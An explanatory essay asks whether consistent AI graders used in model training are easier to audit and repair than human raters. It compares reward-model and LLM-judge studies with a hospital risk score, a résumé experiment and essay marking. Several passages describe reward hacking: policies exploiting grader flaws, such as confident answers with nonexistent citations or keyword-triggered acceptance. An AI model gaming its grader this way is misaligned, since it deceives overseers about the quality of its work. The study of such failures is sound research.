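# Is a consistent AI grader easier to audit and patch than human raters?

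## The claim, the objection and the terms

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn partly from grades. During training, a model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person or another AI system. AI graders are cheaper and faster than people. Another argument for them is that they repeat their mistakes, so developers can find, reproduce and repair each one, whereas nobody can debug the inconsistency of a crowd of human raters. The objection, which comes from computer security, is that the model in training can learn to exploit a mistake that recurs every time.

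### How grades train a model

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then trains it on example answers until it follows instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, human raters then read pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Paying people to read every answer that a training run produces would be too expensive, so developers usually use the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts the score a new answer would get. A standard formula turns the scores of two answers into a predicted chance that raters prefer one to the other. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give the higher-scoring answer a chance of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices. The model being trained to answer prompts, called the policy, then writes answers, the reward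 model scores them in place of the raters, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy. This process repeats throughout the training run.

In AI feedback, a language model called a judge replaces the human raters. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave a judge instructions, a text and two candidate summaries, and measured the probability it assigned to answering "1" or "2". They trained a reward model on those probabilities and used it to train a policy, then did the same with human labels. People preferred the AI-feedback summaries to those of a model trained without the grading stage 71% of the time, and the human-feedback summaries 73% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. They also tried skipping the reward model and having the judge score each answer from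 1 to 10 during training.

Whether feedback comes from humans or an AI, it is often used to train a fixed reward model, which then grades the policy's answers. Human raters are inconsistent, but in the usual set-up that inconsistency is in the reward model's training data, and the trained model gives the same answer the same score every time. This blurs the contrast in consistency on which the argument for AI graders depends. The reward model also makes errors that no rater made. It learned from answers written by an early version of the policy, and as training changes the policy, the new answers become less like the ones in that data. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale".

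### The claim

A grader is consistent if it gives the same answer the same grade each time. The case for preferring a consistent grader needs five premises:

1. The grader repeats its errors. An answer that fools it today will fool it tomorrow.
2. Queries are cheap, so an auditor can try thousands of variations on a suspicious answer.
3. An auditor can trace a repeated error to a cause, such as a loose instruction or a bad batch of training data.
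4. A fix stays fixed. Once developers patch the grader, by changing its instructions, rules, training data or weights to remove a known error, nobody has to remind it.
5. Human raters offer none of this.

Few people have written the argument out for graders inside a training loop. Those who use AI feedback, like Lee and colleagues, tend to defend it on cost, speed and results. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, come closest, though they had the evaluation of finished systems in mind. They point out that researchers can rarely hire the same people twice, and that people who have done a task before are likely to rate differently the second time. An AI evaluation is easier to rerun if researchers record the model, the random seed and the settings. The best AI grader also cost them less than $5 for 200 stories, compared with $140 for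 an English teacher.

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes the repair loop. Policy experts write a content rule and label a few examples. GPT‑4 labels the same examples without access to the experts' labels. The experts then study the disagreements, ask the model to explain its labels and reword the rule. OpenAI says this takes hours instead of months. GPT‑4 is moderating online posts here, though, not grading a model in training. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan makes the argument more fully, about algorithms in medicine and hiring.

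Some of these premises are weaker than others. A language model that samples its output at random repeats itself only roughly. Three samples from one of Chiang and Lee's models agreed exactly on between 35% and 69% of the human-written stories, depending on the quality being rated, and agreement rose as the researchers reduced the randomness. Chiang and Lee also warn that a provider may update its model, after which nobody can rerun the old one, so only developers who control the grader's weights can rely on a fix lasting. The premise about people is the weakest of the five, because employers can rewrite guidelines, retrain raters and have several of them read the same answer. It is still true that nobody can rerun a person and that these measures cost more than the equivalent work on a model.

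Lee and colleagues noticed that their judge's preference depended partly on which of two answers came first. They had the judge compare every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. The argument is strongest in cases like this one, where the error is regular, the fix takes one extra query per pair, and a policy can hardly exploit the error because it doesn't control the order in which the judge reads the answers.

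### The objection

The security writer Bruce Schneier says good engineering means thinking about how to make things work, but in *The Security Mindset* (2008) he asks engineers to think about how someone could make them fail. In *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research* (2008), he adds that most software vulnerabilities never appear in normal operation, only when an attacker deliberately exploits them. An auditor who tests a grader only on ordinary answers may therefore miss serious flaws.

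A model in training may find a grader's flaws even if it is not an attacker and has no wish to deceive anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the general point in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), where one speaker says, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." The speaker imagines a system that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about $10^{2400}$ different inputs, and supposes that $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. Inputs chosen without regard to the flaw, even at a billion a second, would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but a process that selects for misbehaviour may find one quickly.

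Reinforcement learning is such a process, because it selects for whatever earns reward, including a grader's errors. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward through the grader's mistake instead of by doing the task better. Schneier's *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) mentions a simulated creature that made itself tall enough to cross a distant finish line by falling over it, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bump sensors at the rear. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) traces a progression from such simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated cyberattacks, though it finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models reward hack more often.

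The objection's point about consistency draws on a comparison of locks in *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016). Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and picking one doesn't guarantee success with the next lock of the same design. Electronic hotel locks may share a design flaw that lets one forged card open every door, and attackers will keep using the flaw until somebody fixes it. A thousand copies of one AI grader resemble the hotel's locks because they share the same flaws, while a thousand human raters are more like mechanical locks, at least if their weaknesses differ. When a grader's error earns the same reward every time, training can reinforce the behavior that exploits it.

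The two sides also have unequal tasks, since defenders must cover every possible attack and attackers need only one flaw. Schneier (2012), in *How Changing Technology Affects Security*, borrows a phrase from Clausewitz and calls this "the position of the interior". The security engineer Ross Anderson gave a numerical example in 2001, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *Why Information Security is Hard* reproduces. In his example, a program has a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing. The attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year and the defender for 10 million. Anderson writes that after a year the attacker has found one bug and the defender 100,000, but the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only 10%. (His inputs in fact give 10,000 bugs and 1%, which is worse for the defender.) Easy querying of a grader helps both sides, but in training the attacker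 may even get more tries than the defender, since a long run can send the grader more answers than any auditor will.

Some security people think this picture is too gloomy. *The worst truism in information security* rejects the slogan that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) reverses the slogan: an intruder leaves many traces, and the defender has to notice only one. Anderson himself acknowledged that a single fix may remove a large family of bugs. These replies apply fairly well to training. An exploit that earns a high reward will appear many times in the training logs, and developers can stop the run and read them. But someone has to recognise the exploit's outputs as bad answers, which is easy if the policy has begun to repeat a strange phrase and hard if it has learned to write falsehoods that also persuade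 the developer.

The dialogue from MIRI also distinguishes two kinds of repair. A programmer worried about the theft of a password file may encrypt it and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide a second one. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form from which even the system cannot recover the password, so a thief who reads the file finds nothing the system will accept. Adding a line to a judge's instructions for each known trick is the first kind of repair. It may work, but it is safe only if the developers have thought of every trick.

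### An invented example

Whether a repeatable error does harm depends on how much reward the policy would get otherwise. In an invented example, a policy in training faces a hard question, and its honest attempts earn reward 20% of the time. It can also give a particular bad answer, such as a confident one that cites a nonexistent source. A consistent grader that cannot detect such citations always accepts this answer. Human raters accept it 1 time in 10 if they err independently, and 6 times in 10 if they share a bias, perhaps because they all trust a citation they have no time to check.

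| Grader | Accepts the bad answer | Rewards an honest attempt | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent grader with the flaw | 100% | 20% | the bad answer |
| Raters who err independently | 10% | 20% | the honest attempt |
| Raters who share a bias | 60% | 20% | the bad answer |

If $a$ is the rate at which the grader accepts the bad answer (its false-positive rate for that answer), $h$ the rate for honest attempts, and $p$ the share of the time that the policy gives the bad answer, then the average reward is $h + p(a - h)$. It rises with $p$ whenever $a$ is greater than $h$. Noise has no protective power of its own. It protects only when it pushes acceptance of the bad answer below the honest rate. Make the question so hard that honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, and the bad answer pays even with the independent raters. Make it easy, with honest success at 70%, and the shared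 bias stops paying, while the consistent grader's flaw still does. (How soon a policy takes up a paying flaw also depends on how often it happens to produce the bad answer to begin with.)

Using a panel of raters reduces independent errors but worsens errors from a shared bias. If five raters decide by majority vote, they accept the bad answer less than 1% of the time when they err independently and 68% of the time when they share the bias. A reward model combines ratings in a similar way. An ideal one, trained on many single ratings, would give the bad answer a steady score of about 0.1 if the raters erred independently and about 0.6 if they shared the bias. In the second case, the human raters have also produced a stable target.

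Human raters do share errors in practice. MIRI retells an early case of reward hacking in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball hovered in front of it instead, which fooled the human observer. Anyone with the same view would have made the same mistake. Yudkowsky makes the general point in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes the item in full. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns those errors as well. If he is right, human raters are more consistent than is assumed in the argument for AI graders, and they are consistent in their errors, where consistency does the most harm.

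Experiments with automatic checkers, programs that mark answers right or wrong, support the main point of the example. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes training two models, OLMo and Qwen, against a checker with controlled errors. When the checker flipped rewards at random, training slowed but performance ended at a similar level. The same happened when it consistently rejected correct answers of a certain kind. When it consistently accepted wrong answers of a certain kind, such as those containing a chosen keyword, performance levelled off early or collapsed, depending on which wrong answers it accepted.

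A grader's average error rate can hide such a trigger. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a noisy checker by two rates, one for rejecting correct answers and one for accepting incorrect ones, and combines them into a single measure of how far the checker is from random guessing. That measure is a sensible summary of random noise, but a grader that accepts 1% of all wrong answers may accept one particular wrong answer every time, and training will push the model toward that answer.

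The objection also has a limit, because it applies only to regular errors that the policy can turn into reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty checkers, observes that other regular errors behave much like noise. In its example, the tests for a set of basic programming exercises let some wrong programs pass. This inflated the reward during training, but accuracy on new problems did not change, and the share of programs wrongly rewarded did not grow over 800 training steps.

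### Consistent and correct

A consistent grader can still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small AI judges score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. One judge gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the answers, the other for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and were about 23 and 10 points too high. This was a small study by one author, the answers came from a very weak model, and the nine humans agreed with each other unusually closely for such work (an average correlation of 0.967). It still shows that a judge can give highly repeatable scores that agree poorly with human ones.

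Manning's summary of "Synthetic Data", a chapter in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Noise means error that varies from one rating to the next, and bias means error that leans the same way each time. Repeated sampling reduces noise but not bias. The chapter treats the low noise of AI labels as a convenience at the start and their bias as a source of trouble later. This conclusion is more cautious than the claim, which rests on the same facts.

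Accuracy matters to the policy as well as to the auditor. *Checking the Checkers* reports that judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

### Four tests

The claim combines four achievements that may not occur together in practice: finding an error, reproducing it, repairing it, and having the repair hold once something optimises against the grader.

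Measuring a low score is not enough to find an error. Tiwari showed that one judge marks 23 points too high on average, but a developer cannot tell from an average which answers to look at or what to change. A full audit is a deliberate search for a grader's errors, with recorded results, and it becomes red-teaming when people or programs try to make the grader err. Reproducing an error means submitting the same answer again, or one built on the same pattern, and getting the same wrong grade. Consistency helps most with reproducing errors, and this is where the advantage over human raters is clearest.

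A repair needs a definite change to the grader and a check on answers that were not used to design it, because a patch may fix only the examples that prompted it. The repaired grader should also still accept good answers, because a grader can avoid all false positives by rejecting everything.

The security objection depends on the last question. Old examples cannot settle it, because training will produce new ones. Answering it requires training a policy against the patched grader, or running another search against it, and checking whether the error returns in the same or a slightly altered form. The search may also find a different flaw, in which case the grader has failed even though the patch held.

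## A hospital risk score and a résumé experiment

In his newspaper column *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), Sendhil Mullainathan compares two studies he helped conduct. One was an experiment on American hiring managers, and the other examined a score that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Both found discrimination against Black people. He likens the hiring experiment to a covert operation, which took months and led to no remedy. The hospital study was a statistical exercise, and by the time he wrote the column, he and his colleagues had built a prototype of a corrected score.

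The hospital score is much like a reward model, because its developers fitted it to past data to predict a number that stands in for what its users want to know. But neither study involved a language model or a policy in training.

### The résumé experiment

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They altered the résumés of real job seekers and sorted them into stronger and weaker ones. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, the researchers randomly gave one résumé a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They set up voicemail boxes to receive employers'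 calls.

Résumés with White names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, so a White name brought 50% more callbacks. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else about the applicants could explain the gap. A White name raised callbacks about as much as eight extra years of experience. Stronger résumés raised callbacks by 27% for applicants with White names and by 8% for those with Black names, and the 8% gain was small enough to be due to chance.

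As a group, the employers were quite consistent. The gap was 49% in Chicago and 50% in Boston, and it did not differ detectably between industries, occupations, or large and small employers. This shared bias makes human raters a stable target. For a single employer, though, the pattern could not be distinguished from chance. For 83% of the advertisements, nobody got a call. Employers favoured the White applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46. If those 46 were luck, similar luck probably explains many of the 111, and the researchers could not tell which.

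Sending more résumés to each employer would make it easier to identify the ones that discriminate. By the usual statistical formula, an auditor would have to send one firm about 1,100 résumés of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the average size. If the firm called back 15% of White applicants and 5% of Black ones, the auditor would need only about 140 of each. Mullainathan acknowledges that newer research was already "finding clever ways to detect discrimination", so the failure to identify a culprit was partly a limit of this experiment. He thinks correcting people's bias is harder than detecting it, and writes that training people to notice their implicit biases seems to have a modest effect at best.

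### The hospital score

Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so they use software to predict who needs it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in October 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers, Mullainathan and a colleague, examined one widely used risk score at a large academic hospital. The software calculated each patient's score from a year of insurance claims, excluding race. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

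Mullainathan compares the audit to asking the algorithm "what would you do with this patient?" over and over. The researchers used about 100,000 scores that the hospital already had on file, one per patient per year, covering 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. They linked each score to the patient's health records for the year it was meant to predict, including diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory results.

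Their test of bias was whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. If $R$ is the score and $H$ a measure of health, an unbiased score satisfies

$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{White}],$$

where $E$ stands for the average. The score failed this test badly. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients with the same score also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

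Obermeyer and colleagues could also explain the error, because they knew that the developers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical spending over the coming year. If spending replaces health in the equation above, the score passes. At the median score, for instance, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so a score that predicted spending accurately understated how sick they were relative to White patients. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport and time off work, to distrust of the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients.

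### Changing what the score predicts

A model's label is the quantity it is trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors in the same way but with different labels, then tested them on patients whose data they had held back from training. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all spending | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
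|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the Black share. The score became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was its stated purpose. The new share is still well below the 46.5% in the simulation, which relied on knowing how sick each patient turned out to be. Mullainathan's statement that removing the bias would more than double the number of Black patients receiving help is based on the simulation, so it overstates what a practical fix would do.

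The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its national data for 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The difficult part was recognising that spending was the wrong thing to predict and choosing something better. The inputs and training method stayed the same, and nobody had to find a faulty line of code. Obermeyer and colleagues say that producing new labels takes a deep understanding of the field. Being able to reproduce the algorithm's errors would have helped little with that, although it made the effect of each new label easy to measure.

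The hospital data also allow a direct comparison with human judgement, since doctors had some say in who joined the programme. The doctors corrected little of the bias, if any. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

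### Records and access

The researchers also measured the doctors' decisions from stored records, without inventing patients. This suggests that Mullainathan's contrast is partly between two kinds of access. He was an outsider in the résumé study, but in the hospital study he had the inputs, the scores, the label and the outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues call this access rare. They write that companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so outside researchers have to rely on workarounds such as audit studies. The résumé experiment was an audit study. In *Unabashed Bias*, a law review article, Omar calls the hospital algorithm a "black box" and says this made the extent and cause of its bias hard to identify.

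For this reason, Mullainathan wants companies to store all the inputs to an algorithm, including the data they used to build and test it, much as financial firms must keep records of their dealings. He also wants a well-funded regulator with highly trained auditors to examine those inputs. He writes that algorithms can reduce discrimination under proper regulation, which the United States did not have.

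He had worked out the legal side of this with three co-authors in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019). They concede that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code. An auditor has to run it, and can then test whether changing one feature of an applicant would have changed the decision. No manager can answer that question reliably, because a manager may lie or may sincerely not know. They also distinguish the algorithm that scores people from the one that builds it by learning from data. An auditor can inspect the data the second one received and the outcome it was trained to predict, which is where the error lay in the hospital case. They warn that without a duty to keep these records, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

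An AI developer that trains its own grader already meets most of these conditions, because it can keep the training data and rerun the grader at any time. Outsiders who want to check its work are in the same position as the résumé researchers unless the developer gives them access.

### The scores in use

Correcting a prototype does not correct the score that hospitals use. Optum, the part of UnitedHealth Group that sells the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients, according to Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Omar adds that the manufacturer defended the score's accuracy for its original purpose and called on its customers to make sure underserved patients got care. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that Optum was also working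 with the researchers on a remedy.

Within days, New York regulators told UnitedHealth to prove that the algorithm was not biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The researchers also offered to help health systems build unbiased scores for free, and Mullainathan says there were "many takers". But Obermeyer and colleagues described adding the improvements to Optum's product only as a goal for a future round of development.

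The later evidence is discouraging. More than four years after the study, Ziad Obermeyer said in written testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". He was speaking of a family of scores that predict cost, and did not say whether Optum's was still in use. Mullainathan is right that software is easier to update than people's minds, but someone has to decide to update it, and a company selling a cost predictor can truthfully say that it predicts costs. Obermeyer proposed that public health programmes use their buying power to require two steps, neither of which needs access to the code. Developers would state openly what their algorithm predicts, and someone would test its accuracy on independent data, overall and for protected groups.

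### A measure from outside

The auditors could check the score against diagnoses and laboratory results, which came from neither the score nor its label. A blood test result doesn't depend on what an insurer paid last year. Health records are imperfect, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on file, but the diagnoses and the laboratory results supported the same conclusion. If the auditors had only had the spending data, they would have compared predicted spending with actual spending and found almost nothing wrong.

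Developers of reward models are often in that position. They commonly check whether a model predicts human raters' choices on answers not used in training. If the raters share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, a model that has learned the bias will do well on this check. The auditor needs another way to know which answers are good. An auditor can verify arithmetic or test code, but the usual reference for an essay or a piece of advice is more human ratings.

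Hiring software has the same difficulty. Axios reported in *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) that Mullainathan's column met "plenty of resistance", some of it from people who think AI has no place in certain high-stakes decisions. The computer scientist Manish Raghavan, who led a review of 19 companies that sell hiring software, had a more specific doubt. He told Fortune (2019) that vendors say their customers' workforces are becoming more diverse, but that recommending more people does not guarantee that they are the right people. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, whereas the hospital had health records even for patients the score passed over.

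The analogy with training also breaks down because nobody was optimising the patients to raise their scores. A patient doesn't develop a different illness because the software overlooks the one she has. Auditing ordinary patients was therefore a reasonable way to audit the score. A policy's answers do change in response to its grades, hence the security objection. (People can adapt to a grader as well, when they know what it rewards.)

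### The four tests

| Test | Hiring managers | Hospital score |
|---|---|---|
| Found | On average, but not for any one firm | Yes, together with its cause |
| Reproduced | The same gap in two cities, but no way to rerun one manager's decision | Yes, by the manufacturer on 3.7 million patients |
| Repaired | No | In a prototype, while many similar scores stayed in use |
| Held under optimisation | Not tested | Not tested |

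The hospital score could be given a test of the last kind. Suppose an insurer paid clinics more for patients with high scores under the new label. Clinics would have a reason to record more chronic conditions, and scores might rise without patients getting sicker. A few years later, an auditor could compare the scores with laboratory results to check whether the repair still worked.

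## Essay scoring by people and by machines

Exam essays resemble a model's answers more closely than patients do. A marker reads free text and scores it, there is often no single right answer, and the writer wants a high mark and may adapt to what earns one. Exam boards have decades of experience in managing human markers, and machines have marked essays alongside people since the 1990s. Essay marking is therefore a good test of whether an AI grader gives the same essay the same score each time, and of how it compares with trained people.

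### How exam boards check human markers

Human raters make errors that an exam board can measure. Severity is a tendency to mark everything too low or too high, and drift is a change in severity over time. The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of an essay influences marks that should be separate, such as those for grammar and argument.

Exam boards first train their markers on sample scripts with agreed marks. In double marking, two people mark the same script independently and a senior examiner settles large disagreements. Boards that mark on screen also mix in seeded scripts, which senior examiners have already marked, without telling markers which ones they are. If a marker strays too far from the agreed marks, the board can stop them and have someone else re-mark their scripts. Comparing a marker's results on early and late seeded scripts shows whether their marking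 has drifted.

Seeded scripts, which have agreed marks and are mixed in with a marker's other work, show which markers are erring and whether they are too harsh or too lenient. This weakens the premise that nobody can debug human raters, although the scripts don't show why a marker went wrong, and a marker may recognise one that is reused.

Without such preparation, even experts can disagree badly. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners mark 15 exam answers and deliberately skipped the usual calibration round. Three language models marked the same answers using the same regulation and model solutions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models.

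Most of that gap came from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The regulation doesn't say how to mark such an answer. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. On the remaining twelve answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. The sample is small, but it illustrates how human inconsistency can be useful, because the examiners' disagreement shows the Bar Council which rule it needs to write. None of the 26 models in an extended panel consistently took the strict examiner's view. An auditor with only the models' marks would have had much less reason to notice the missing rule.

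### An audit of twelve judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested twelve language models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen for faults familiar to exam boards. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data, although the only evidence for the date is the author's own records. The models marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had already marked each essay. Every model marked each of its essays at least three times, using a written guide. The study cost about $460, and few studies of human markers could afford so complete a design.

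The judges differed widely in severity. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. A developer choosing a judge could easily miss this 219-point spread because the usual check is correlation with human marks, which a constant offset doesn't change. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

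The trained people were far closer to each other. On the English essays, the two human markers' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages covered between 15% and 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' were still 8 to 15 times as large. (The people had training, whereas the judges had only the guide.)

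A constant offset matters a great deal to a student near the pass mark. In training it does little harm, because adding 50 points to every answer doesn't change which answers score highest. Errors about particular answers are more dangerous. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variation in the Brazilian marks separates the two:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their topics | 60.2% |
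| Some judges being harsher than others overall | 16.7% |
| A judge's particular view of an essay or topic | 15.3% |
| Differences between repeat markings by the same judge | 7.8% |

The 15.3% recurred each time the judge marked the essay and was about twice as large as the variation between repeats. Some of it is legitimate difference of opinion, but a policy could learn to exploit such a consistent quirk.

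Averaging a judge's repeat markings reduces only the 7.8%. On just one of the four sets of English essays, the best judge came closer to human marks than the two trained people came to each other.

### Marking the same answer again

How far a judge repeats itself depends partly on a setting called temperature. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives each possible next token a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula as a reward model's, but first divides each score by the temperature, $T$:

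$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose an AI judge is about to write a mark. The token "7" has a score of 2, "8" has a score of 1, and these are the only two options. At a temperature of 1, the mark will be 7 in 73% of runs. At 0.7, the setting in Sunkavalli's main test, it will be 7 in 81% of runs. At zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token, so the mark should always be 7.

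Sunkavalli repeated part of the audit at temperature zero and found that the higher setting had caused between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge. One judge became perfectly repeatable. Lowering the temperature reduced this noise but left the judges' bias largely unchanged, with no judge's average moving by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

A judge that compares two answers can also change its mind about the winner. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of answers and asked for a verdict on each pair 50 times. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that disagree with the most common one:

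$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

At a temperature of 1, the flip rate averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature zero, over ten repeats, it fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes flips more likely. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so some apparent flips may come from a steady preference for whichever answer appears first, a systematic error that an auditor would miss by treating those flips as noise.

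The flips were spread unevenly across the pairs. At a temperature of 1, each judge changed its verdict more than 20% of the time on 8 of the 29 pairs, but GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10. Randomness mainly affects close calls. If a judge strongly prefers a bad answer, that answer will probably be rewarded nearly every time, whatever the temperature.

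A model's consistency also depends on the task and on which model is used. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times each. When the models checked whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, their self-agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha. When they compared chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

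Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, found much more consistent scoring at Khan Academy, an online education provider. Four newer models judged whether students had met specific criteria in 900 conversations about maths. Even at a temperature of 1, the models agreed with themselves at a kappa of 0.89 to 0.97, on a scale that also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. With a single marking, they agreed less with the majority of three trained people, at 0.70 to 0.76. Taking the majority of seven markings produced no significant gain, since a model that misreads a criterion usually misreads it every time.

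Making a judge more repeatable can make it less accurate. In Frohn's study, the smallest model's agreement with people fell from 0.75 at temperature 1 to 0.56 at temperature 0, although agreement hardly changed for the two steadiest models. Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges were about as accurate without random sampling as in a typical single run with it, but a majority vote over three such runs was one to three percentage points more accurate than either.

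### Why temperature zero is not enough

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had their three main judges mark the 15 bar-exam answers three more times at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus was effectively deterministic, with an alpha of 0.998 across the repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

Part of the explanation is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the result. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Real machines keep many more digits, but a language model performs so many additions that tiny differences can build up. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can decide which one scores higher, and every later token then builds on different text.

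Rounding makes results vary only when the order of the additions changes. The usual cause is batching, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). A server processes several users' requests together to save time, and the software may order its additions differently for batches of different sizes, so the same request can produce a different answer depending on how busy the server is. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) lists further causes, including the type and number of processors and the precision of the arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) includes AI judging among the practices that rely on the false assumption that the same input always gives the same output.

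Engineers can remove this variation, but the system then runs more slowly. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab published routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these gave identical output in 1,000 runs of one model, but reduced the amount of work the system could do by about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, a program for serving language models, later cut that loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a more efficient method for systems where only some requests need identical output. The system generates text at normal speed, checks it, and redoes any part that fails. The extra work is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need identical output.

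A developer that runs its own grader can accept this tradeoff, but a customer sending answers to someone else's server usually can't. Training can also work around the problem with a reward model, which produces a number directly instead of writing one out, so rounding normally changes only the last digits. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its written verdict, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids random sampling.

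### When the judge changes version

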